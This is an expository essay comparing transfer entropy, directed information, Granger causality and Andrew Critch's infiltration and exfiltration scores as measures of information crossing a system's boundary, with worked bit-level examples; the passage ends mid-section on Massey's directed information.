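# Transfer entropy, directed information and causal information flow as measures of boundary crossing

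## What is a boundary crossing, and what would it mean to score one?

A boundary separates the inside of a system from everything else. Cell membranes, skin, network firewalls and national borders are boundaries, and all of them let some things through. Light reaches a person's brain through the eyes, and the person's intentions reach the world through speech and movement. A boundary crossing happens when information gets past a boundary other than through channels like these. The concept belongs mainly to agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment research that tries to work out what an agent is in general, and it draws on information theory and the mathematics of cause and effect.

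Researchers in those two fields have developed several quantities that might score a crossing. Transfer entropy, from the physicist Thomas Schreiber, and directed information, from the information theorist James Massey, use observed statistics to measure how much one process helps to predict another. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani's information flow is based on what would happen if someone set the source by hand. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) measures the strength of an influence by how far a system's statistics shift when someone cuts the connection.

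In October 2022, in a series of posts listed in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed two scores designed for boundaries, one for inward crossings and one for outward crossings. Both closely resemble transfer entropy and assume a particular model of the world.

### The world in four parts

In Critch's model, Wₜ is the complete state of the world at time t. The sequence W₀, W₁, W₂, … forms a Markov chain, so once Wₜ is known, earlier states don't help predict later ones. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the present one. Together with a distribution over starting states, it determines φ, a probability distribution over entire histories. Time runs in steps along a single line, which Critch knew conflicts with relativity but thought harmless for the purpose.

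Each state then splits into four parts, Wₜ = (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ). V is the interior, which Critch calls the "viscera", and E is the environment. The boundary between them has an active part, A, and a passive part, P. A consists of the features that the interior mainly controls, which amount to the system's actions. P consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, which amount to the system's perceptions. World states correspond one-to-one with combinations of values for V, A, P and E. For a bacterium, V might cover the chemistry inside the cell, A the motors that turn its flagella, P the receptors on its surface, and E the rest of the universe.

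The parts need not be regions of space. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that genes, memes and algorithms have no physical outline, and that the world does not come already divided into objects. Critch agreed with the distinction but wanted "boundary" to cover these cases too, since a social boundary is often easier to express in abstract variables than in particles.

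An arrow from one part to another means that the first part at time t directly influences the second at time t+1. There are sixteen possible arrows among the four parts, and Critch permits twelve of them.

| From, at time t | To interior V | To active boundary A | To passive boundary P | To environment E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior V | permitted | permitted | missing (exfiltration) | missing (exfiltration) |
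| Active boundary A | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Passive boundary P | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Environment E | missing (infiltration) | missing (infiltration) | permitted | permitted |

The environment may act directly on the system's perceptions, but not on its interior or its actions. The perceptions may then act on anything. The interior may act on the world only through the active boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* illustrates the outward case by noting that other people learn what someone thinks from words and actions, not by reading the mind directly. Active inference, a theory of living systems that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, uses a nearly identical partition. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), internal processes also have no direct influence on sensory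 ones, and external processes have none on active ones.

No real boundary achieves this perfectly. Viruses enter the body by routes people neither notice nor control, and brain activity disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field. A December 2025 post, *unsupervised agent discovery*, claims that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the limit that the speed of light sets on influence. So the practical question is how weak the four missing arrows are, and answering it takes a few tools.

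### Bits, graphs and interventions

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives the formula by counting typical sequences. A long run of N tosses will almost certainly be one of about 2^(N × H) such sequences, so a thousand tosses of the biased coin carry about 469 bits.

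Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that remains about X after an observer learns Y. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the uncertainty that learning Y removes. Witten illustrates this with a bad telephone line. Suppose Alice sends Bob the results of fair coin tosses and the line reverses one in ten at random. Bob starts with one bit of uncertainty about each toss. After hearing the result he has 0.469 bits left, so he has gained 0.531 bits of information.

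Conditional mutual information, the quantity in Critch's scores, applies the same calculation for an observer who already knows a third variable: I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z). Suppose X and Y are two people's reports of the same fair coin toss Z. The reports share 1 bit, but for someone who saw the toss, the second report adds nothing to the first, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Knowing Z can also increase the shared information. Suppose X and Y are separate fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match. X and Y share no information, but someone who knows Z can work out one toss from the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. Statisticians call Z a collider in this case because X and Y jointly determine it.

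Relative entropy measures how badly a theory q describes data that follow p: D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ). If a coin always lands heads and the theory is that it is fair, the relative entropy is 1 bit per toss, and after ten tosses the theory gives the observed run a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The measure is not symmetric. If the coin is fair and the theory is "always heads", the relative entropy is infinite, because one tail refutes the theory. It is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. Witten shows that mutual information is itself a relative entropy, between the real joint distribution of X and Y and the one they would have if they were independent. Similarly, the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z), used below, is the average of D(p‖q), in bits, when p is the distribution of X given both Y and Z and q is the distribution of X given Z alone.

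All of these quantities describe dependence, not influence. A causal graph draws variables as nodes and direct influences as arrows, with no loops. An intervention, do(x), sets a variable to x from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. For Janzing and colleagues, X directly influences Y if intervening on X changes the distribution of Y while further interventions hold every other variable constant. They also assume the causal Markov condition, under which a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. Suppose one fair coin toss switches two lamps on for heads and off for tails. Anyone who sees the first lamp on knows that the second is on too, and the lamps share 1 bit of mutual information. But someone who switches the first lamp on by hand will find the second on only half the time, because neither lamp influences the other.

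### The two scores

Critch's definitions are

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

where Agg is some way of combining the values from different times into one number. Imagine an observer who knows the interior and the whole boundary at this moment and wants to predict the interior and the active boundary one step later. Infiltration is the number of bits by which knowledge of the environment would improve the prediction. For exfiltration the observer knows the boundary and the environment, tries to predict the passive boundary and the environment, and learns the state of the interior. In Garrabrant's terms, a boundary that holds against the first kind of crossing protects the inside's free will, and one that holds against the second protects its privacy.

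A system of four bits shows what infiltration measures. The environment E is a fresh fair coin toss at every step. P copies E, V copies P and A copies V, each one step late. Every toss reaches the interior after two steps, but infiltration is 0 bits, because the current V and P determine the next V and A. If V instead copies E directly, the next V is a coin toss that the current V, A and P don't reveal, and infiltration rises to 1 bit per step. If that direct copy flips one toss in ten at random, infiltration is 0.531 bits, as on Bob's telephone line. Likewise, if the interior tosses a private coin at each step and the environment copies it directly, exfiltration is 1 bit.

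Both scores measure only dependence from one time step to the next. If a single coin toss set a bit in both the interior and the environment at the same instant, the two would share that bit, but neither score would increase. Critch's graph excludes this case because it allows no common cause within a time step.

Critch left Agg open, naming averaging, discounted averaging and the maximum as candidates. If a hole opens for one step out of a hundred and lets 1 bit through, the average is 0.01 bits, the same as for a steady leak of 0.01 bits at every step. The maximum distinguishes these cases, giving 1 bit for the brief hole and 0.01 for the steady leak, but it also gives 1 bit for a hole that lets 1 bit through at every step. Discounted averaging gives earlier steps more weight. If each step has nine-tenths the weight of the one before and the weights add up to one, a 1-bit leak at the first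 step scores 0.1 bits, and the same leak fifty steps later scores about 0.0005. That could suit a forecaster who cares most about the near future, but it makes the score depend on which step is counted as the first.

A single breach adds nothing to an average over an infinite history, so the long-run average can be exactly zero even when breaches occur, as long as they become rare enough. If the maximum, the discounted average or the average over a finite stretch is zero, then infiltration was zero at every step covered, because conditional mutual information is never negative.

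### What zero infiltration buys

Besides separation, Critch's full definition of a living system requires that its boundary and interior together make decisions that keep the system going, including its capacity to make such decisions. To state this formally, Critch introduced the decision rule, a function r that takes only V, A and P as input and returns probabilities for the next V and A. It could be a neural network with the weights as adjustable parameters. The true transition function also takes E as input. Any decision rule therefore leaves out the dependence on E, and infiltration measures how much is left out.

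The argument takes a few lines. By the prediction-cost form of conditional mutual information, infiltration at step t is the average over present states of

D( Pr(v′,a′ | v,a,p,e) ‖ Pr(v′,a′ | v,a,p) )

where v′ and a′ are the next values of the interior and active boundary. Relative entropy is never negative, so the average is zero only if every term is zero, which means that the two distributions agree in every state that has some probability of occurring. In that case the distribution on the right, which does not involve e, is a decision rule, and it describes the system's behaviour at that step exactly. The converse also holds. If some decision rule gives the true probabilities, then e makes no difference to them once v, a and p are known, and infiltration is zero.

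The same algebra says something about leaky boundaries. Suppose the error of a rule r is the average relative entropy between the true probabilities and those that r supplies, which is one of the options Critch offered. Then the error splits into two pieces:

error(r) = infiltration at step t + average D( Pr(v′,a′ | v,a,p) ‖ r(v′,a′ | v,a,p) )

Choosing a better rule r can reduce the second piece to zero but doesn't change the first. So infiltration is the smallest error that any decision rule can have. With the garbled hole, the best rule predicts a fair coin for the next V and has an error of 0.531 bits per step. A rule that predicts heads with probability 0.8 has an error of 0.853 bits per step, and better modelling of the system could remove only the extra 0.322 bits.

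According to Critch, if a rule fits well over some period, then infiltration stayed small during that period and the system did not enter states where the rule fails. A rule can describe a foolish organism perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence of good judgement.

Exfiltration has a matching result. A situation rule, which takes A, P and E and returns probabilities for the next P and E, describes the surroundings exactly when exfiltration is zero. Critch connected a lasting situation rule with an organism having a niche, an environment that stays hospitable to it.

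A boundary crossing need not be a violation. In Critch's example, one paramecium opens its boundary to exchange DNA with another. If the other's decision rule keeps working and leads it to open up too, information crosses and no decision is overridden. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* drops that distinction and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's boundary.

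### The quarrel over active and passive

Garrabrant thought Critch's post was wrong in how it split the boundary into an active part, A, and a passive part, P. In a comment, Garrabrant suggested defining A as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing out of the interior, and P as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing in from the environment. Together they would cover the boundary, but they might overlap. Another option was to define A as wherever the agent takes its interventions to happen, and P as wherever it takes its perceptions to happen. Those parts might leave some of the boundary uncovered.

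Critch replied that the definition already allowed for mixtures, since it assigned a feature to A or P according to what *primarily* controls it. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors, could determine how much of each feature the interior controls and how much the environment does. A and P would then cover the boundary without overlapping. Garrabrant agreed that this was roughly in the post, but did not agree that the result was natural. Such a rule splits the features cleanly by definition, but some will still look as if both sides control them, or neither does.

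This dispute affects the scores. For example, a boundary feature's next value might record whether the interior's bit and the environment's bit match, where both bits are independent fair coins. Each side controls the feature equally, so the Shapley value gives a tie. Assigning the feature to A counts the environment's influence on it as 1 bit of infiltration, while assigning it to P counts the interior's influence on it as 1 bit of exfiltration. The direction of the crossing therefore depends on the label, even though the system is the same. Adding the two scores would hide the problem in this example, but it would also lose the distinction between inward and outward that the split was meant to provide.

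### Is it the right quantity?

An experiment on simulated chemistry shows how much the choice of boundary variables can matter. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots which grow, divide, compete for food and die. Friston's theory holds that such a system should have a Markov blanket, a boundary whose state, once known, makes inside and outside independent of each other. Pearson took the average concentration in a spot's core as the interior, the average in a ring just outside the spot as the exterior, and the net flow of the two chemicals across the edge as the boundary. Unlike Critch's scores, the test compared inside and outside at a single moment.

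Across 96,315 observations of spots, the interior and exterior shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on the flow across the edge raised this to 0.130. When Pearson conditioned on the concentrations at the edge instead, the figure was 0.061. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so it is a collider, a variable that both sides affect. Once the flow is known, a high concentration inside implies a high one outside, just as knowing whether two coins match lets us infer one from the other. Most of the 0.130 therefore cannot be read as leakage through the edge. A band of surrounding fluid about one spot radius thick did screen the interior from the fluid beyond it, as Pearson would expect of any field with short-range effects.

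Critch's scores avoid this problem if the four parts cover the whole state of the world. Without arrows from E to V or A, the next interior and active boundary depend only on V, A and P, so infiltration must be zero. Pearson worked with averages, as anyone measuring a real organism would have to, and with averages the score isn't guaranteed to be zero.

Even when the complete state is known, a conditional mutual information of zero does not rule out causal influence. Janzing and colleagues describe a case in which Z causes X and X strongly influences Y, but X is a copy of Z. I(X;Y|Z) is then zero, because anyone who knows Z already knows X. The same thing happens in the four-bit system if the environment's coin is tossed once and keeps its value forever, P copies it, and the hole is reopened so that V copies E directly. From the second moment on, P and E hold the same value, so infiltration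 is 0 bits and a decision rule that uses only P predicts the interior perfectly. But the interior still takes its value directly from the environment through the hole, so it is unclear whether conditional mutual information is the right quantity for scoring a boundary crossing.

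## What does transfer entropy measure, and is infiltration a case of it?

Transfer entropy measures how much one process's past helps to predict another process's next value, beyond what the second process's own past already provides. Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) introduced it more than twenty years before Critch defined infiltration. Many physicists who wanted to trace influence between the parts of a complicated system from recordings alone used time-delayed mutual information, the number of bits that one series shares with another series one step later. Ordinary mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, so it has no direction. The delay adds one, but Schreiber objected that the measure still doesn't separate information that passes from one system to the other from information that both have because of a shared history or a shared input.

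Delayed mutual information can be positive in a direction where there is no influence, so reading it as a flow can be misleading. Suppose a binary source Y flips with probability 0.1 at each step and a target X copies Y one step late, so that influence runs only from Y to X. The delayed mutual information from Y to X is 1 bit, because the next X is the current Y. From X to Y it is 0.320 bits, because X holds Y's previous value, and Y changes slowly enough that this value helps predict its next one.

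### Conditioning on the target's own past

Schreiber's repair was to compare transitions instead of states. If Y has no influence on X, then X's last k values give the same probabilities for its next value as those k values together with Y's last l values:

p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) = p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, yₙ⁽ˡ⁾)

Here xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for X's k most recent values and yₙ⁽ˡ⁾ for Y's l most recent values. Transfer entropy is the relative entropy between the two sides, averaged over histories:

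T(Y→X) = Σ p(xₙ₊₁, xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, yₙ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [ p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾, yₙ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(xₙ₊₁ | xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

This is the conditional mutual information I(Xₙ₊₁; Yₙ⁽ˡ⁾ | Xₙ⁽ᵏ⁾). It is directional because T(Y→X) measures how much Y changes X's transitions, T(X→Y) measures how much X changes Y's, and one can be zero when the other is not. For the slow bit and its copy, with k = l = 1, transfer entropy is 0.469 bits from Y to X and exactly zero from X to Y. It is zero from X to Y because Y's current value already contains all the information that X's older copy has about Y's future. It is below 1 bit from Y to X because X's current value partly predicts the next bit it will copy from Y.

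Schreiber usually preferred l = 1, to save computation. A poor choice of k can cause larger errors. Suppose X repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, driven by a clock that is not in the recording, and Y copies X one step late. With k = 1, a forecaster who sees a 0 in X cannot tell whether 0 or 1 comes next, but can tell from Y, which holds X's previous value. Transfer entropy from Y to X is then a full bit, even though the influence runs from X to Y. With k = 2 it is zero. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) accordingly recommends that k should in general go to infinity. A larger k requires more data, because each extra past value of a binary target doubles the number of histories whose probabilities have to be estimated.

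### Schreiber's three tests

Schreiber first tried the formula where the direction of influence was known. In a ring of 100 numbers, each number took its next value from a rule f applied to a mixture of itself and its neighbour on one side:

x(m, n+1) = f( ε x(m−1, n) + (1−ε) x(m, n) )

The coupling strength ε is the neighbour's share, and influence runs only towards higher m. For the first test f was the tent map, which doubles a number below 0.5 and sends any other x to 2 − 2x. Schreiber recorded only whether each number lay above or below 0.5, set k = l = 1, discarded the first 100,000 steps and averaged ten runs of 100,000 more. Forward transfer entropy followed the curve α²ε²/ln 2, with α fitted at 0.77, which gives about 0.002 bits per step at ε = 0.05. Backward transfer entropy was consistent with zero. Delayed mutual information, the older measure, was consistent with zero in both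 directions, so it did not detect the coupling.

The second test used the Ulam map, f(x) = 2 − x², with 10,000 recorded steps at each coupling. Schreiber kept the numbers continuous this time and estimated probabilities by counting moments at which the system's values lay within 0.2 of each other. Backward transfer entropy was consistent with zero at every coupling. Delayed mutual information was larger in the forward direction, but around ε = 0.18 it was clearly above zero in both directions. Near that coupling the ring settles into a pattern that repeats every two steps and every two positions, and there delayed mutual information is 1 bit while transfer entropy is zero. Schreiber counted the zero as a success, since a repeating pattern produces no new information to exchange. But each number still takes 18% of its input from its neighbour, so transfer entropy would mislead someone using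 it to check whether a connection exists. Infiltration similarly fails to detect the hole when the environment's coin never changes.

The third test used a real recording, the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, sampled twice a second. Mutual information at a delay of half a second was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than the reverse over a wide range of resolutions. This fits the patient's breathing, which came in bursts that seemed to start when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber added that both signals could instead be responding to some external trigger. This recording is much weaker evidence than the two rings because nobody knew the right answer in advance.

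### The link to Granger causality

Economists already had a test in the same spirit. In 1969 Clive Granger proposed that Y causes X, in a statistical sense, if Y's past improves a forecast of X beyond what X's own past allows. The usual version fits two linear regressions, one on X's past alone and one on the pasts of both, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of their error variances:

F(Y→X) = ln( error variance without Y / error variance with Y )

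*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that F is twice the transfer entropy for processes with a joint Gaussian distribution. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is a constant plus half the logarithm of its variance. Transfer entropy is a difference of two conditional entropies, so the constants cancel, leaving half the logarithm of the variance ratio, which is F/2. If Y's past halves the error variance, F is 0.693 and transfer entropy is 0.347 nats, or 0.5 bits.

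The equivalence is useful because statisticians know how the Granger estimate behaves in large samples when there is no influence, so they can test it for significance. Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy. Outside the Gaussian case, the two measures can disagree completely. For example, if Y is a fresh coin toss at each step and X's next value records whether X and Y currently match, the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit, but a linear regression detects no influence. Barnett and colleagues also cautioned that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure.

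Correlation between X and Y lowers both Granger causality and transfer entropy. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a penalty for this correlation in Granger causality and extends it to transfer entropy with a one-step history. For example, if X's next value is a weighted sum of its present value, Y's present value with weight 1, and noise, and Y and the noise both have variance 1, then transfer entropy equals ½ log₂(2 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the present values of X and Y. Although the weight on Y stays the same, transfer entropy falls from 0.5 bits at ρ = 0 to about 0.125 bits at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 1.

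### Infiltration, term by term

Schreiber suggested that when a third process Z is known to drive both X and Y, one can condition on it as well. Barnett and colleagues wrote out this conditional transfer entropy and allowed each of the three processes to be a whole bundle of variables, as Critch's four parts are. With one step of history for everything, it reads

T(Y→X | Z) = I(Xₙ₊₁; Yₙ | Xₙ, Zₙ)

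Each of Critch's scores fills in the same slots.

| Slot in the formula | Infiltration | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Target's next value | Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ | Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ |
| Target's present value | Vₜ, Aₜ | Pₜ, Eₜ |
| Source | Eₜ | Vₜ |
| Third process | Pₜ | Aₜ |

So infiltration at one step is the transfer entropy from the environment to the interior and active boundary, conditional on the passive boundary. Conditioning on a third variable serves a different purpose here than it did for Schreiber. The passive boundary is the legitimate channel for outside influence, so conditioning on it keeps information the system could already perceive from counting as infiltration.

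Conditioning on P also detects holes that a simpler score would miss. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) distinguishes apparent transfer entropy, which conditions only on the target's past, from complete transfer entropy, which also conditions on the target's other causes. Infiltration is a complete transfer entropy. Suppose the interior's next bit records whether the passive boundary's bit matches a fresh coin toss in the environment. The apparent transfer entropy from E to V is zero, because the toss alone does not help predict the interior's next bit. Once P is known, the toss determines that bit, and infiltration is 1 bit.

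The real difference between the two quantities lies in the history. Schreiber's k exists because a recording usually shows only part of a system, and a long past can stand in for what the recording leaves out. Critch's Wₜ leaves nothing out, so infiltration conditions on the full present state of the interior and boundary and ignores their past. That past can still matter, since V, A and P without E are not a complete state. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, derived the relation for a system S and an environment E that together form a Markov chain:

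I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ₋₁, Sₙ)

The left side is the one-step score, and the last term is the score with two steps of history. The one-step score is larger by the information that the system's previous state would have provided. The same algebra works when the boundary is included, so infiltration is never smaller than its long-history counterpart.

The gap can be as large as the whole infiltration score. Suppose P shows each of the environment's coin tosses for one step, and the environment records each toss and passes it into the interior through a hole one step after it has disappeared from P. The present V, A and P carry no information about the incoming toss, so infiltration is 1 bit. A forecaster who remembers what P showed one step earlier already knows the toss, so the two-step score is zero. The one-step score seems better for a boundary, because the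 interior did not keep the toss and could only have got it from outside at that moment, through the hole. The long-history score instead tests whether the environment supplied anything that the system had not been shown before. In the extreme case of two bits that swap values at every step, transfer entropy with a long history misses both influences.

### Earlier scores of openness

Critch was not the first to apply this expression to a system and its surroundings. In 2006 Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost defined the information flow into a system as I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ) and called the system informationally closed when it is zero. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, restate the definitions and build a theory of consciousness on them. A rock that nothing touches is closed, but trivially, because its state is independent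 of its surroundings. The interesting systems carry information about the environment and are closed anyway. Bertschinger and colleagues measured this non-trivial closure as

NTIC = I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) − I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ)

They described two ways to achieve non-trivial informational closure (NTIC). A system can model the environment and use its own state to anticipate what the environment will do to it, or it can copy a predictable environment. If the environment alternates between 0 and 1 and the system copies it one step late, NTIC is 1 bit and the flow from environment to system is zero. Chang and colleagues note that closure does not imply causal independence, and zero infiltration does not imply it either.

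Conversely, a process can learn a perfect model of its data source without ever becoming closed. In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) call the flow term a transfer entropy and calculate it for a process that counts the outcomes of independent random draws. A Bayesian observer needs only these counts to estimate the probabilities, so the process ends up with a perfect model of the source. For a fair coin, the flow still stays at 1 bit per toss forever, because each new toss changes the count in a way that no earlier count could predict. NTIC grows without limit, reaching about 3.4 bits after 100 tosses.

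Under Critch's division of the boundary, if each toss appears in P before the counter reads it, infiltration is zero and the learner is open only through its perceptions. Bertschinger's flow makes no exception for a proper channel, so it is 1 bit per toss whether P belongs to the system or to the environment.

In *The information theory of individuality*, an expanded version of the 2014 paper, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) use the same flow to look for biological individuals without assuming membranes or replication. They call it environmental determination and compare it with two measures of how much information a system carries into its own future. Organismal individuality, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state. Colonial individuality, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is the information it gives when the present state of the environment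 is already known.

Krakauer and colleagues worked this out on two binary units, a system and an environment, with adjustable strengths for the system's dependence on itself, on the environment and on the two jointly. With the dependence on the environment set to 2 and the other two strengths at zero, the system copies the environment correctly 98.2% of the time. If the environment is random, the flow from environment to system is 0.87 bits per step. If the environment keeps its own value 98.2% of the time, the flow falls to about 0.17 bits, because the system's last state already predicts its next one. The mechanism connecting the two units is identical in both cases. Krakauer and colleagues describe the missing flow as internalised. This makes the flow awkward as a boundary score, because it depends on how predictable the environment is as well as on how leaky the boundary is.

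Their algebra also shows that moving a variable from the environment into the system lowers the flow by the information that variable gave about the system's next state. The move also raises the flow by the information the remaining environment gives about the variable's own next state, beyond what the system's states give. The organismal and colonial measures, by contrast, never decrease as the system grows, so neither can locate a boundary unless the researcher adds a penalty for size.

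Biologists have begun to apply these ideas. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, from 2025, treats a group of species in a simulated ecosystem as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding more species makes the prediction worse. *Community First Theory*, from 2026, applies closure to dividing cells of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*. Early on, 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. Around the eight-cell stage, 27% had futures that depended mostly on their own states, though they remained correlated with their siblings. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

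Causal blankets, another idea from 2020, are constructed so that the separation holds, rather than used to score a given boundary. The sensory part of a blanket is the smallest summary of the exterior's past that, given the interior's own past, predicts the interior's future as well as the whole exterior would. The active part is defined the same way, with interior and exterior swapped. Given the sensory part, the transfer entropy from the rest of the exterior is therefore zero by design. Every process with two parts has such a blanket, even without a steady state or Markov dynamics, but how useful it is to describe the process in terms of perception and action depends on how tightly the two parts are coupled. A causal blanket shows what a system is sensitive to, but not whether something got in by the wrong route, because a hole in a membrane would become part of the blanket's sensory side.

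### The synergy objection

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy does not measure a flow. In their main example, the source Y is a fresh coin toss at every step, and the target X starts as a fair coin. The target's next value is the exclusive-or of the present source and the present target, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Transfer entropy from source to target is 1 bit, but neither the source's past nor the target's past alone helps predict the next target value. Conditioning on the source's past instead would assign the whole bit to the target, since I(Xₙ₊₁; X's past | Y's past) is also 1 bit. James and colleagues conclude that this single bit belongs to the two pasts jointly and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to the source.

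The underlying mistake, on their account, is to treat conditioning as subtraction. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) had already split the information two sources give about a target into a part unique to each, a redundant part that either could supply, and a synergistic part that only the two together supply. Delayed mutual information is the source's unique part plus the redundant part, and transfer entropy is the same unique part plus the synergistic part. Conditioning on the target's past therefore removes the redundancy, as Schreiber wanted, but also adds synergy, which he did not mention. Krakauer and colleagues accept the split and reserve information flow "in the narrow sense" for the unique part, while noting that researchers still dispute how to calculate the parts.

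The objection applies to Schreiber's own first test, a ring of coupled tent maps. Coupling makes a site more likely to go to 0 when it matches its neighbour and to 1 when they differ, which is a noisy exclusive-or. To the accuracy of Schreiber's approximation, neither the neighbour's bit nor the site's own bit predicts the site's next bit alone, so the transfer entropy he measured was all synergy. It still revealed a real connection that delayed mutual information could not detect. The objection therefore seems to be more about the measure's name than about a defect in it. James and colleagues themselves accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject interpreting it as a transfer.

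The effect also occurs outside logic gates. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) finds that synergy affects transfer entropy in linear Gaussian systems. Take a target that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and adds an independent source and independent noise, each with variance 1. The source's present value shares 0.07 bits with the target's next value, but transfer entropy is 0.5 bits, because knowing the target's present value removes most of the unrelated variance in its next one. If the source's whole history is used, delayed mutual information also reaches 0.5 bits and the net synergy disappears.

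The replies have gone in two directions, one of which is to separate the kinds of flow. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) distinguishes intrinsic flow, which comes from the source alone, from shared and synergistic flow. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) measures intrinsic flow by conditioning on a degraded copy of the target's past and taking the smallest value that any degree of degradation yields. Conditioning on a perfect copy gives transfer entropy, and conditioning on a copy degraded to a constant gives delayed mutual information. Intrinsic flow is zero for the exclusive-or and 1 bit for a target that copies a fresh coin flip.

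The other reply is to keep transfer entropy and define "transfer" to fit it. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* defines transfer as what a source provides about a target's next state in the context of the target's past, so the synergy counts as transfer. *Unravelling the Flow of Information in a Nonequilibrium Process* (2025) still gives the older reading, that transfer entropy captures purely exchanged information, although the exclusive-or example rules this out.

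The intrinsic measure would be a poor substitute for infiltration as an inward boundary score. Suppose a hole lets a fresh coin toss in the environment either flip the interior's bit or leave it alone, while the active boundary ignores the interior. Infiltration is 1 bit, all of it synergy, and the intrinsic score would be zero. If the active boundary instead copied the interior's old bit, the old and new bits together would reveal the toss and the intrinsic score would jump to 1 bit, even though the hole is unchanged. Infiltration is right to count the flip as a crossing, because the toss determines at every step whether the interior changes. But the objection does show that the score can't be read as the amount of environmental information now stored inside, because in the first version of this system nobody could recover the toss from the interior's new bit.

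## What does directed information add when influence runs both ways?

Transfer entropy measures each direction of influence separately, as do infiltration and exfiltration. But an interior and its environment usually act on each other continually, so some of what comes in is a response to what went out earlier. Directed information comes from a theory of two-way communication, and it has an exact rule for how the two directions add up to the total information the two sides share.

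### Marko's theory of two-way communication

Shannon's theory has a transmitter that produces messages and a receiver that takes them in. In 1966 the engineer Hans Marko began to treat both parties as sources, each producing symbols partly on its own account and partly in response to the other. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, describe the three quantities of the theory. A party's total information is the uncertainty about its next symbol for someone who knows that party's own past. Its free information is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both pasts. The difference is the directed transinformation, the part that comes from the other side:

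T(X→Y) = lim I(Xⁿ; Yₙ₊₁ | Yⁿ)

Here Xⁿ is the sequence X₁, …, Xₙ, and the limit is over increasingly long histories. Suppose a party's next symbol is binary, with 50–50 odds given only its own past and 90–10 odds given both parties' pasts. Of its 1 bit of total information, 0.469 bits are free, meaning they remain uncertain given both pasts, and 0.531 bits come from the partner.

This is transfer entropy with unlimited memory, defined more than thirty years before Schreiber's version. It also implies that the share of Y's total information that comes from X and the share of X's that comes from Y can't add up to more than one, so the two parties can't both be only repeating each other.

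The first applications were to animals. Mayer (1971), in *Gruppenverhalten von Totenkopfaffen unter besonderer Berücksichtigung der Kommunikationstheorie*, applied the theory to pairs of squirrel monkeys. Their behaviour came close to a fourth-order Markov chain, so the next act depended on roughly the last four. While dominance was passing from one animal to the other, Mayer saw two typical strategies. Marko (1973), in *The Bidirectional Communication Theory*, also used monkey group behaviour as an example, and Tsur and colleagues report two patterns that Marko named the dictator and the hero. A dictator produces more free information than its partner and passes more to the partner than it receives. In the hero pattern, both animals produce about the same amount of free information, but one influences the other more strongly. A two-party analysis can't tell whether one monkey was responding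 to the other or both were responding to a third, so it can't establish the influence these names suggest.

### Massey's definition and channels with feedback

In 1990 James Massey took up Marko's idea for a different purpose, the theory of communication channels. Massey's directed information from X to Y over n steps is

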